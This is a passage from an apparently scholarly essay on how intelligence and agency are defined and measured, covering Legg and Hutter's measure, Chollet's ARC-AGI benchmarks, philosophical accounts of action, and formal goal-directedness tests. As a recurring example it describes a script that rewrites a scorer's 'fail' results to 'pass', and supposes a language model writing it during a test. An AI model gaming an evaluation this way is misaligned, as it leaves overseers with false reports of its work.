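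A policy that ignores rewards acts the same way in an environment and its twin, so it loses in one what it gains in the other and scores exactly zero overall. In the toy case, Gift now has a twin that takes away 1 whatever the agent does, so the blank policy's gain and loss cancel. The policy that always presses also falls to zero, as does any fixed sequence of actions. This result is stronger than balance, which guarantees a zero only for the random agent.

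One drawback of symmetry is that some agents have negative intelligence, because they seek punishment as skilfully as others seek reward. Alexander and Hutter compare them to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every answer right. They consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure, but of a different ability. Another drawback is that some totals become undefined. If an environment gives rewards of +1 and −1 alternately forever, the running total never converges, so Alexander and Hutter have to restrict the formula to environments where this can't happen.

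A policy can also ignore rewards without being trivial. Suppose a chess program always plays to win, whatever rewards it receives. In the twin of the chess environment, it wins just as often but loses reward each time, so its total under the symmetric measure is zero, the same as the blank policy's. This score is defensible if intelligence means learning what a new situation requires, but it gives the program no credit for built-in skill, however great.

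Alexander and Hutter narrow the choice of reference machine but don't settle it. A machine can still be chosen to give high scores to policies that are only slightly less trivial. For example, an environment could begin with a tiny reward, then give a large reward for pressing a button and a penalty for a blank. Its twin swaps the rewards and penalties. On a symmetric machine that gives these two environments nearly all the weight, a policy that presses if the first reward is positive, and outputs blanks otherwise, scores close to the maximum. Such machines exist, and Alexander and Hutter use one dominated by a single environment and its twin to prove another result.

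### Chollet's definition

None of these repairs applies to a lookup table. Leike and Hutter show that a table of AIXI's first actions, followed by one fixed action forever, can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score if the table is long enough. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence, replying to Block that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

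François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. A measure of intelligence must therefore account for the system's prior knowledge, how much practice it had, and how far the new task differs from the old ones. A table that holds all the answers starts with great skill but acquires none, and the blank policy acquires none either.

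Comparing systems on this basis requires deciding which prior knowledge is fair. Chollet allows what he calls Core Knowledge, which he takes to be innate in humans and which includes the ideas that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. He deliberately uses humans as the point of comparison, whereas Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid favouring any species. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark based on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

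### Brute force and random play on the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet released such a benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, with his definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task uses a different rule, so memorised answers should be useless.

Brute-force search still solved some of the tasks. The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of the test. The winning program searched through combinations of hand-written operations on grids. With 100 operations, for example, there are a million possible chains of three, and a computer can try each until one reproduces all the examples. The program reads its input, so its 20%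 is not a floor score. But people wrote the operations and the computer only tried combinations of them, so Chollet would count little of this as intelligence. Programs of this type dominated for about three more years, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports scores below 20% until 2024. A new method, in which a neural network continues to train during the test, then reached 53.5%.

Uniqueness also protects less well against a system that has practised on enough similar tasks. A developer can have a model invent millions of ARC-style puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, perhaps unintentionally. While solving a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, calling colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC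 nor the code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that exposure.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and has a handful of actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers also try to keep the games from resembling one another by comparing program lengths. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

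Before accepting a game, the designers run a random player on it. They first run it for up to 50,000 steps to find levels that can be beaten by accident. In a longer check of a million steps, the random player must not beat any level after the first. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial, so the designers accept that a random player will sometimes beat it. A null agent makes no progress, because the game changes only when the player acts.

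The scoring gives almost no credit for accidental success. For each completed level, it compares the number of actions the agent took with the number taken by people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for using more actions than a human is quadratic and that later levels count for more. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the credit. If people need 20 actions for the tutorial level and a random player completes it by chance in 2,000, the player gets (20/2,000)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.01%, of the credit for the level that counts least.

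The 2025 preview had more lenient rules. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the preview ranked agents by the number of levels they completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. The best system in the preview, a small neural network that learned by trial and error, scored 12.58%. The foundation reported that leading models scored below 1% on the full benchmark in March 2026.

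Counting actions penalises brute force only in the game itself. The scoring rules don't count reasoning steps, tool calls or retries within the system. An agent that has worked out the game's rules could write its own simulation of the game, try millions of move sequences there and play only the best one. The foundation calls it an "opinionated decision" to reduce time, data, computation and risk to a single count of actions. The count allows a direct comparison with people, who can also think for as long as they like before they move. But two agents that finish a level in the same number of actions get the same score, even if one used a million times as much computation.

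## Philosophical criteria for being an agent

Legg and Hutter's formula gives a score to anything that produces outputs, so even a blank policy counts as an agent under it. Most philosophers and many engineers set stricter conditions, but they disagree about whether an agent needs particular inner workings, whether its goals must be its own, and whether agency comes in degrees.

Four cases show how far apart the conditions are:

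- a machine that receives messages and outputs only blanks
- a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C
- a script that runs once, opens the file where a scorer keeps its results, and changes every "fail" to "pass"
- a language model in a scaffold, such as the agent at the airline's service desk

### Acting for reasons

Philosophers of action start by distinguishing what people do, such as walking down stairs, from what happens to them, such as tripping. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) ties this difference to whether we can ask the person "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason for doing it. If we can, the action is intentional. The question doesn't apply if the person didn't know they were doing it.

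Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) gave the standard view its usual form. A reason consists of a desire, or some similar attitude, and a belief about how to satisfy it, and together they cause the action. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes that the switch will turn on the lamp. He unknowingly also warns a prowler outside. Davidson says that the man did only one thing, which was intentional when described as flipping the switch but not when described as warning the prowler. On this view, an agent is something that does at least some things intentionally.

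Davidson included causation because a person can have one reason for an action but do it for another. The causal requirement leads to the hardest case for his view, which he raised himself. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause his hand to open, yet he doesn't let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the belief and desire have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

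Animals are a further difficulty, since Davidson thought only creatures with language could have beliefs. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) rejects a definition that requires beliefs and desires because it would exclude most animals. Language models raise the opposite problem, because they produce fluent language but may have no beliefs. Functionalists define mental states by the part they play in turning inputs into outputs. They can point out that a model told to expect rain will infer that you should take an umbrella. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) denies that language models are autonomous agents, but concedes that this position is hard to maintain from a functionalist standpoint.

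### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably, and across many situations, by assuming that it has them. This criterion doesn't require looking for beliefs inside the system. Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance. For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its program, but it is far quicker to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. He allowed that a thermostat has a handful of beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, and even fewer desires. He saw no point between thermostats and people where real beliefs begin.

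The stance applies only where it adds predictive power. Dennett excluded a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay exactly where it is, because we already knew that it would stay put. The same reasoning excludes the blank machine, since "it wants to stay silent" gives us no prediction that we couldn't already make from "it outputs blanks".

The tampering script looks more like an agent, because we can say that it wants a high score and believes that the scorer's file determines it, but this supposed desire predicts the script's behaviour only in the situation its programmer had in mind. If someone renamed the file, a capable system that wanted a high score would look for the new name, while the script would stop with an error.

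Block's lookup-table machine is a harder case for Dennett. The intentional stance predicts its conversation as well as a person's, because the programmers chose replies that a person might give. If behaviour alone determines whether something is an agent, the machine is one. Dennett's limit on search would exclude it, but Block objected that applying this limit requires looking inside the machine.

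### Norms that come from the system itself

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) treats evidence from behaviour alone as much weaker than evidence about the underlying mechanism. It also finds many existing definitions of agency incomplete, because they use terms such as "action" and "goal" without defining them. These definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this idea, the paper derives individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity as conditions for agency.

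Individuality means the system separates itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would also be an agent and would need an observer of its own, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because its own chemistry keeps rebuilding the membrane around it.

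Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its activity. It can't simply mean that the system supplies the energy, since a gliding bird uses the wind and spends little of its own. Nor can it be a matter of statistical influence, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in nearly the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for control over the conditions of the interaction:

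d*S*/d*t* = *F<sub>Q</sub>*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G<sub>Q</sub>*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H<sub>T</sub>*(*S*)

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. In the top two equations, *S* and *E* each change in response to both states. The bottom equation holds only for an interval *T*, during which the system's state changes *p*, a part of *Q*. The diver's muscles change *p* by taking her from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. The blank machine never changes the conditions of its interaction, so its Δ*p* is always zero.

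Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by its own standards. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they aren't actions because they don't serve any norm. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's needs, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards sugar satisfies all three conditions because it maintains its own boundary, controls its own movement, and needs the sugar to survive.

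This definition counts a bacterium as an agent but excludes nearly every useful machine. A thermostat fails because someone built it and chose the temperature, and a freezing room does it no harm. Barandiaran and colleagues also rule out systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside. They don't require an agent to be alive, since a self-sustaining network of habits could have its own norms. They admit that the asymmetry condition is unfinished, because a modeller can often choose whether to treat a change as part of *p* or as an ordinary change in *S* or *E*. What counts as an agent then partly depends on the observer, which the individuality condition was meant to prevent.

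### Engineering definitions

Engineers usually want a definition that helps them build and compare systems. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat fits this definition, and so does the blank machine if outputting a blank counts as an action. Programmers often include "do nothing" among a system's possible actions. Russell and Norvig don't regard such cases as counterexamples, because they offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

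Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described a weak and a strong notion of agency in *Intelligent Agents* (1995). Under the weak notion, an agent works without direct human intervention, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and communicates with other agents or people. The strong notion adds mental concepts such as belief and intention. A thermostat isn't an agent even under the weak notion, since it doesn't communicate and arguably takes no initiative.

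Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, sought a formal definition to separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to an environment and keeps sensing and changing it, both to further its own agenda and to influence what it will sense later. A payroll program that reads the hours worked, prints the cheques and stops would not qualify, because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next. A thermostat qualifies if a temperature chosen by the householder counts as its own agenda.

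The blank machine can affect its later input by accident, as when a judge responded to Cleverbot's silence by typing "shhh". But it doesn't stay silent in order to get a response, so it still fails Franklin and Graesser's definition.

Later definitions put more weight on adaptation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) attributes "functional agency" to a system that chooses actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. For example, a robotic gripper can change how it grasps to compensate for a finger that has become less responsive. The thermostat doesn't qualify, because it has no model of outcomes and can't adapt.

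Systems that qualify have functional agency to different degrees. A language model adapts by using the conversation so far, without changing its parameters, while a person can recognise that a whole way of thinking is wrong and abandon it. Miehling and colleagues require a system to have some freedom in choosing how to pursue its objective, but the objective may come from someone else.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, also allows an agent's goals to be set by others. He defines an agent by four parts: a goal, a policy generator, a memory that persists across interactions, and an interface through which the agent observes and acts. The policy generator works out a course of action while the system is running. Foster distinguishes an agent, which pursues a goal, from a process, which executes a program. His definition excludes a robot that follows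 a predefined path and a language model without memory.

Planning programs complicate this distinction. NASA's Remote Agent planned a spacecraft's actions a quarter-century ago, and a language model is a fixed function once training ends. Foster replies that older planners needed engineers to describe the possible states and the effect of every action beforehand, while a model with tools must often work out for itself what a tool will do and which observations matter. He treats the difference as a continuum with agency at the far end, so his definition is clear only for systems well away from the middle.

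### The dispute over language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions from *Defining Agency* to ChatGPT and find that it fails individuality and normativity. It fails individuality because people maintain the model, and because it's unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the task. It fails normativity because its standards come from outside, through the error measure its developers used in training, and because nothing it writes puts its existence at risk.

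Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a model can often find its mistakes when asked, but never notices them unprompted. This argument is weaker against models that have learned to check their own reasoning as they go.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less definite about asymmetry. A model without a scaffold only reacts to prompts and keeps no trace of what it has processed. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs. With a scaffold, the model's outputs become part of its later inputs, so it has more influence over what it does next. They accept that this makes the model more of a source of its own activity, but they still call it an automaton because it has no norms of its own.

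Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil model agency on people and higher animals, but they don't require an agent to be alive or conscious. They accept that an agent's first goals come from outside, whether from a programmer or, metaphorically, from nature. But the agent must be able to form new goals, and its history, the actions available to it, and its environment, all of which change, must influence what it does. Their example is a capuchin monkey that learns from its peers to crack things open with a stone for food, and may then try to crack objects it has never seen another monkey open.

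In their view, the language-model agents of 2023 fell short. Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, could plan and run chemical reactions by searching the web and technical documents, running code and operating laboratory equipment. But it kept no history from one experiment to the next and couldn't add to its tools.

The characters in Smallville, a simulated town, came closer. A language model ran each one, stored its experiences and used them to make plans. One character, prompted to organise a Valentine's party, invited nine others, some of whom changed their plans for the day. The characters' creators did not claim that they were genuine agents, but Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling them that within the simulation. They propose combining Smallville's memory with Coscientist's access to the real world, and letting the system learn or write new tools.

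This proposal depends on what counts as a new goal. The airline agent may set itself the task of finding a customer's booking number, even though nobody mentioned a booking number. If such intermediate steps count, almost any planning program forms new goals. If they don't, it is doubtful that the monkey forms new goals either, because it may crack new objects only to find food.

The two sides also disagree about where goals may come from. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil can ask why a programmer shouldn't give a machine its goal if nature can give a monkey its desire for food. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that food is good for the monkey because its body would break down without it, regardless of its evolutionary history. A model that books the wrong flight, however, keeps running as before. This difference is real, but it may have more to do with being alive than with being an agent, and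 only someone who already ties agency to self-maintenance has to treat it as decisive.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin is more willing to attribute agency to machines. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), he argues that systems that learn from reward can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to look ahead can also do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. His argument doesn't automatically cover scaffolded language models, because adding tools and a loop doesn't make a model learn from the results of its actions.

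In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung gives each system a profile of its agency rather than a single yes or no. The profile covers how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. On this view, a scaffold could improve a model's ability to affect the world without making the model's goals any more its own.

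Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold for agency because we treat agents differently from things that only resemble them. They say we rely on machines but don't trust them, and they expect that if language models were agents, we would give them the kind of responsibility we give people. But in their own example of a cat that pushes mugs off tables, regarding the cat as an agent makes us move the mugs, not trust the cat. We may need a yes or no when deciding what to entrust to a system, but that doesn't show that agency itself has a sharp boundary.

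### Verdicts on the four cases

The table applies each position to the four cases. "Own norms" stands for the conditions in *Defining Agency*, "own agenda" for Franklin and Graesser's definition, "new goals" for van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's, and "generated policy" for Foster's.

| Position | Blank machine | Thermostat | Tampering script | Language model in a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for reasons | No | No | No | If it has beliefs and desires |
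| Intentional stance | No | Minimally | No | Yes |
| Own norms | No | No | No | No |
| Russell and Norvig | If a blank is an action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion | No | No | No | Yes |
| Own agenda | No | If the set temperature counts | No | If the given task counts |
| Functional agency | No | No | No | To some degree |
| New goals | No | No | No | If it keeps a history, forms goals and can extend its tools |
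| Generated policy | No | No | No | If it keeps a memory |

The script could get a perfect score on a benchmark, but it is an agent only under Russell and Norvig's definition. It is a tool written by a person, who is an agent on every view. If a language model writes the same script during a test, the script's status doesn't change, and the question is whether the model in its scaffold is an agent.

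The verdicts on the scaffolded model vary most, partly because the positions rely on different evidence. Under the intentional stance, the model and a lookup table with the same behaviour would have to get the same verdict. Foster could count the model as an agent but not the table, because the table already contained every course of action before anyone gave it a goal.

### Refusing and being switched off

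The blank machine fails almost every definition of an agent, but an agent can sometimes act by staying silent or doing nothing. A witness can refuse to answer a question, and an airline clerk can leave a booking alone because the fare rules forbid a refund. The clerk's case fits awkwardly with Davidson's view that actions are events, usually bodily movements, because the clerk may not move at all. A defender can still say that the clerk's inaction is intentional, as long as a belief about the rules and a desire to follow them explain it.

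Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Norm and Action* (1963), called this kind of inaction forbearance. In its weakest form, an agent forbears from doing something if it can do it and doesn't. A switched-off machine can't reply, so it doesn't forbear from replying. A clerk who never noticed the customer's message does forbear from processing it in this weak sense, because he could have processed it, but we wouldn't say that he refused. Stronger forms of forbearance require the agent to know that it could act, or to decide not to.

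An older example from John Locke suggests that a decision can matter even when the agent couldn't have done otherwise. A man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays without trying the door. Locke says that the man stays voluntarily, although he couldn't leave. Similarly, a model might decide not to answer a message just as its connection fails. No reply could have got through, but the model still made a decision, unlike a machine that was switched off.

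Barandiaran and colleagues also allow for inactivity. Their asymmetry condition requires a system to be able to change an interaction at certain times, though in extreme cases the only change it can make is to halt the interaction. An agent can therefore be silent for long periods, and breaking off a conversation can be one of its actions. The blank machine cannot break off the conversation because it never contributed to it.

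An evaluator can test for this difference by changing the reason for inaction. Suppose three systems leave a booking unchanged when a customer asks for a forbidden refund. One has lost power, another crashes whenever a message contains the word "refund", and the third has read the fare rules and found that they forbid the refund. If the evaluator changes the rules to permit the refund but keeps the message the same, only the third system should issue it. Changing only the message would be a weaker test. The crashing system might start working if the customer wrote "money back" instead, because its inaction depends on the message and not on the rules.

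A monk who has taken a vow of silence is harder to identify as an agent. He answers no questions, and he might stay silent even if the airline changed its rules. His silence is still an act, since he keeps it because of the vow and would speak if his abbot released him. A test that varies only the customers' requests and the fare rules couldn't distinguish him from the blank machine, so the evaluator would have to know about the vow.

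## Formal tests of agency and their trivial solutions

Most of the philosophical criteria refer to goals, but few include a way to tell whether a system has any. Economists and AI researchers often use a formal test instead, which is whether the system chooses its actions to maximise a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome). Without further restrictions, every system, including a rock, passes this test.

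### Everything maximises something

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a system receives a reward *r<sub>t</sub>* on turn *t*, and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy *π* is its expected total,

*V*(*π*) = E[*r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …].

If the reward is the same number *c* on every turn, whatever the system does, then *V*(*π*) = *c*/(1 − *γ*) for every policy. Every policy is therefore optimal, so a rock and a blank policy both maximise the reward.

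Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell faced the problem of trivial solutions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is about inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Any method that looks only for a reward that makes the behaviour optimal can correctly return zero everywhere, because all behaviour is optimal under that reward.

Requiring a utility function that favours the system's own policy over others would rule out a constant reward, which fits all policies equally well, but every deterministic policy still has such a function. Let the utility be 1 on each turn if the system does what the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then gives the maximum utility on every turn, and any departure from it gives less. For the rock, the utility is 1 for staying put.

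*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° and can be described as having that goal. The paper adds that a rock might have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. These goals only restate the behaviour, so a useful test has to do more than find a utility function that fits it.

### Comparing an agent with a device

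Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the goal-based description compete with a mechanical one. A device, in their terms, is a system described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, while the description of an agent gives the function it optimises. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M<sub>g</sub>* / (*M<sub>g</sub>* + *M<sub>d</sub>*).

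*M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability that the goal-based description assigns to the system's actual outputs, averaged over a list of possible goals. *M<sub>d</sub>* is the corresponding average over possible input-output rules. An agent can make mistakes, taking a best action with probability 1 − *ε* and some other action with probability *ε*, and the calculation also averages over *ε*.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, and each possible device reacted only to the cell ahead and its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the formula classed it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A 66-step path to a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent's. A hundred random moves were rated 92%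 likely to be a device's, although neither description predicted them well.

The test compares how well each description predicts the system's behavior, regardless of what is inside the system. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose moves without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues still think a goal-based description suits it, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights. Following Dennett, they place the thermostat on the borderline, because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

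They don't consider the blank machine, but the formulas from their experiment apply to it. Suppose it can output a blank or one of three replies on each of ten turns, and it outputs a blank every time. If the machine is a device that chooses among the four outputs with fixed but unknown frequencies, this sequence has a probability of 1/286, averaged over all possible frequencies. Under the goal-based description, if the only goal on the list is to help the customer and a blank never helps, the probability is 1/649,539, so the machine is almost certainly a device.

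Now add "stay silent" to the list and give each goal half the weight. An agent with that goal produces ten blanks with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>10</sup>, which averages 1/11 over all values of *ε*. After halving, *M<sub>g</sub>* is about 1/22, and

P(agent | ten blanks) ≈ (1/22) / (1/22 + 1/286) = 13/14,

or 93%. The machine has gone from almost certainly a device to probably an agent because somebody lengthened the list of goals. A set of devices that gave more weight to constant output would reduce the 93%, but then the result would depend on that choice.

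Orseau and colleagues also consider the far larger set of all computable devices, giving more weight to shorter and faster programs. They warn that everything may then look like an agent, because a device is penalized for its computation while the goal-based description is not penalized for the computation used in planning. They suggest correcting this by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. This may be reasonable, but it is an adjustment made to avoid an unwanted answer.

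### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour fits the goal of stopping the water, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

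Their example is a mouse on three squares in a row, starting in the middle. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter reduces the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns of the change should start choosing left.

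The general procedure treats the system as a network of variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value.

1. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and records whether the mouse's decision rule changes.
2. The experimenter repeats the change after making the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the decision rule still responds, it wasn't responding for the sake of the choice's effects.
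3. To find out what the mouse values, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of its position. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.

The method provably identifies all the agents and their goals under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always choose optimally, break ties consistently, and be able to learn of each change. Real agents don't always meet these conditions, and with weaker assumptions the method can also identify decisions where there are none.

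Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to the thermostat by imagining a heater altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. By the same reasoning, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes after training.

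By the same reasoning, the blank machine isn't an agent, because it outputs blanks whatever a reply would achieve. A programmer might submit a null agent to the airline test because leaving the database unchanged passes four tasks in ten. If the scorer stopped giving credit for this, the programmer would submit something else, so the programmer and the null agent together count as an agent. Brother Jerome's silence in the Turing test is different, because it came from a technical fault and nobody chose it for its effect on the score.

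The thermostat could pass this test with just one more rule, which reverses its switch whenever the room gets colder after it turns the heater on. It would then adapt to the altered heater and count as an agent, at least for that change. The improved thermostat does respond to what its actions achieve, so one might accept this. But its designer had to foresee the change, so the result is little evidence of how it would respond to others.

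A language model in a scaffold could also pass without further training. If the airline swapped the effects of the commands for cancelling and confirming a booking and noted the change in its documentation, a model that read the notice could swap the commands it used.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is based on Dennett's intentional stance. For a single choice among *k* options, it works as follows.

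First, take a utility function *U* and predict how a system pursuing it would behave at each level of competence. In situation *s*, the predicted probability of option *d* is

*π<sub>β</sub>*(*d* | *s*) ∝ exp(*β* E[*U* | *d*, *s*]).

At *β* = 0 the predicted behaviour is random, and as *β* grows the system chooses the best option more and more reliably. Then find the *β* that predicts the actual policy *π* best, and subtract the accuracy of a random guess:

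MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(*π*) = max<sub>*β*</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub>[log *π<sub>β</sub>*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*k*)].

In another mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can smell which side it is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting *β* is log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

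Multiplying the utilities by 2 doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any utility that its actions can't affect, which rules out the constant reward. The score is also lower when a goal is easy to reach, because success is then weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach it. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores the same 0.69 as one that always finds it, because the goal predicts both behaviors equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who objects to this can give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

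The tailor-made utility function is harder to exclude. MacDermott and colleagues note that if enough utility functions are allowed, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the target variables are its own actions. They therefore advise choosing target variables that don't include the actions, and say that measuring a language model against its own output text would tell us little.

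This precaution doesn't always work, as the blank machine shows. Take the airline test with six permitted and four forbidden requests, and simplify each task to a choice between making the requested change and outputting a blank. Let the utility be 1 if the final booking is correct and 0 otherwise. The blank machine makes the right choice 40% of the time, and the best-fitting model also makes the right choice 40% of the time. This gives

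0.4 log 0.4 + 0.6 log 0.6 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.02.

The score is close to zero, as it should be. It isn't exactly zero because the machine is wrong slightly more often than chance, which the measure treats as weak evidence that it is working against the customers. If the utility is instead 1 when the booking is unchanged, the blank machine scores the full 0.69, even though this utility refers to the airline's database and not to the machine's outputs. The database records whether the machine acted, so leaving actions out of the utility doesn't remove the trivial goal.

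A working thermostat also scores 0.69 on the goal of a comfortable room, if we treat it as choosing whether to heat a room that is either too cold or too warm. If someone altered the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would always make the worse choice but keep the same score, because the measure doesn't distinguish the worst choices from the best.

| Test | Blank machine | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
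| Agent or device | Device if the listed goal is to help; 93% agent if silence is also listed | Borderline |
| Adapts to changed effects | No, unless we include a programmer who chose silence | No, unless we include its designers |
| Goal-directedness (maximum 0.69) | 0.02 for correct bookings; 0.69 for unchanged bookings | 0.69 for a comfortable room |

The verdicts on the thermostat in the first two rows come from the papers. The other entries apply the papers' methods to cases the papers don't work out. Only the test that changes the effects of actions rejects the blank machine without relying on a well-chosen list of goals. However, that test requires experiments, while Orseau and colleagues' comparison needs only a record of behaviour.

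### Does agency depend on a frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that no test can avoid such choices. They start from four conditions, mostly taken from *Defining Agency*: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has goals, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in light of those goals. They say that an observer has to make a further choice to apply each condition, and that the four choices together form a reference frame.

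The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is the most familiar case. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a learning program built on a neural network, we could include the whole network in the agent or only its last few layers. Where we draw the boundary can change which policy is optimal, among other things.

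Biehl (2018) argues in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that we must settle an entity's boundary before we look for its goals, because until then we can't say which actions and perceptions over time belong to it. He proposes a measure that picks out patterns in which every part makes all the others more probable. Soap bubbles also have this property, as he points out, so the measure can be used to find entities but not to distinguish agents from other entities.

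The other conditions also require choices. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causal variables we include, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own method depends on this choice. Every system fits some goal, so we need a principle for separating meaningful goals from empty ones. A policy that responds differently to different inputs seems adaptive, but we could also call it fixed, since it always responds the same way to the same input. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on choices they call arbitrary.

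The argument from the boundary is weaker than it looks. One person can say that a null agent doesn't adapt, and another that the null agent and its programmer together do, and both can be right because they are talking about different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that their case also rests on the other three conditions.

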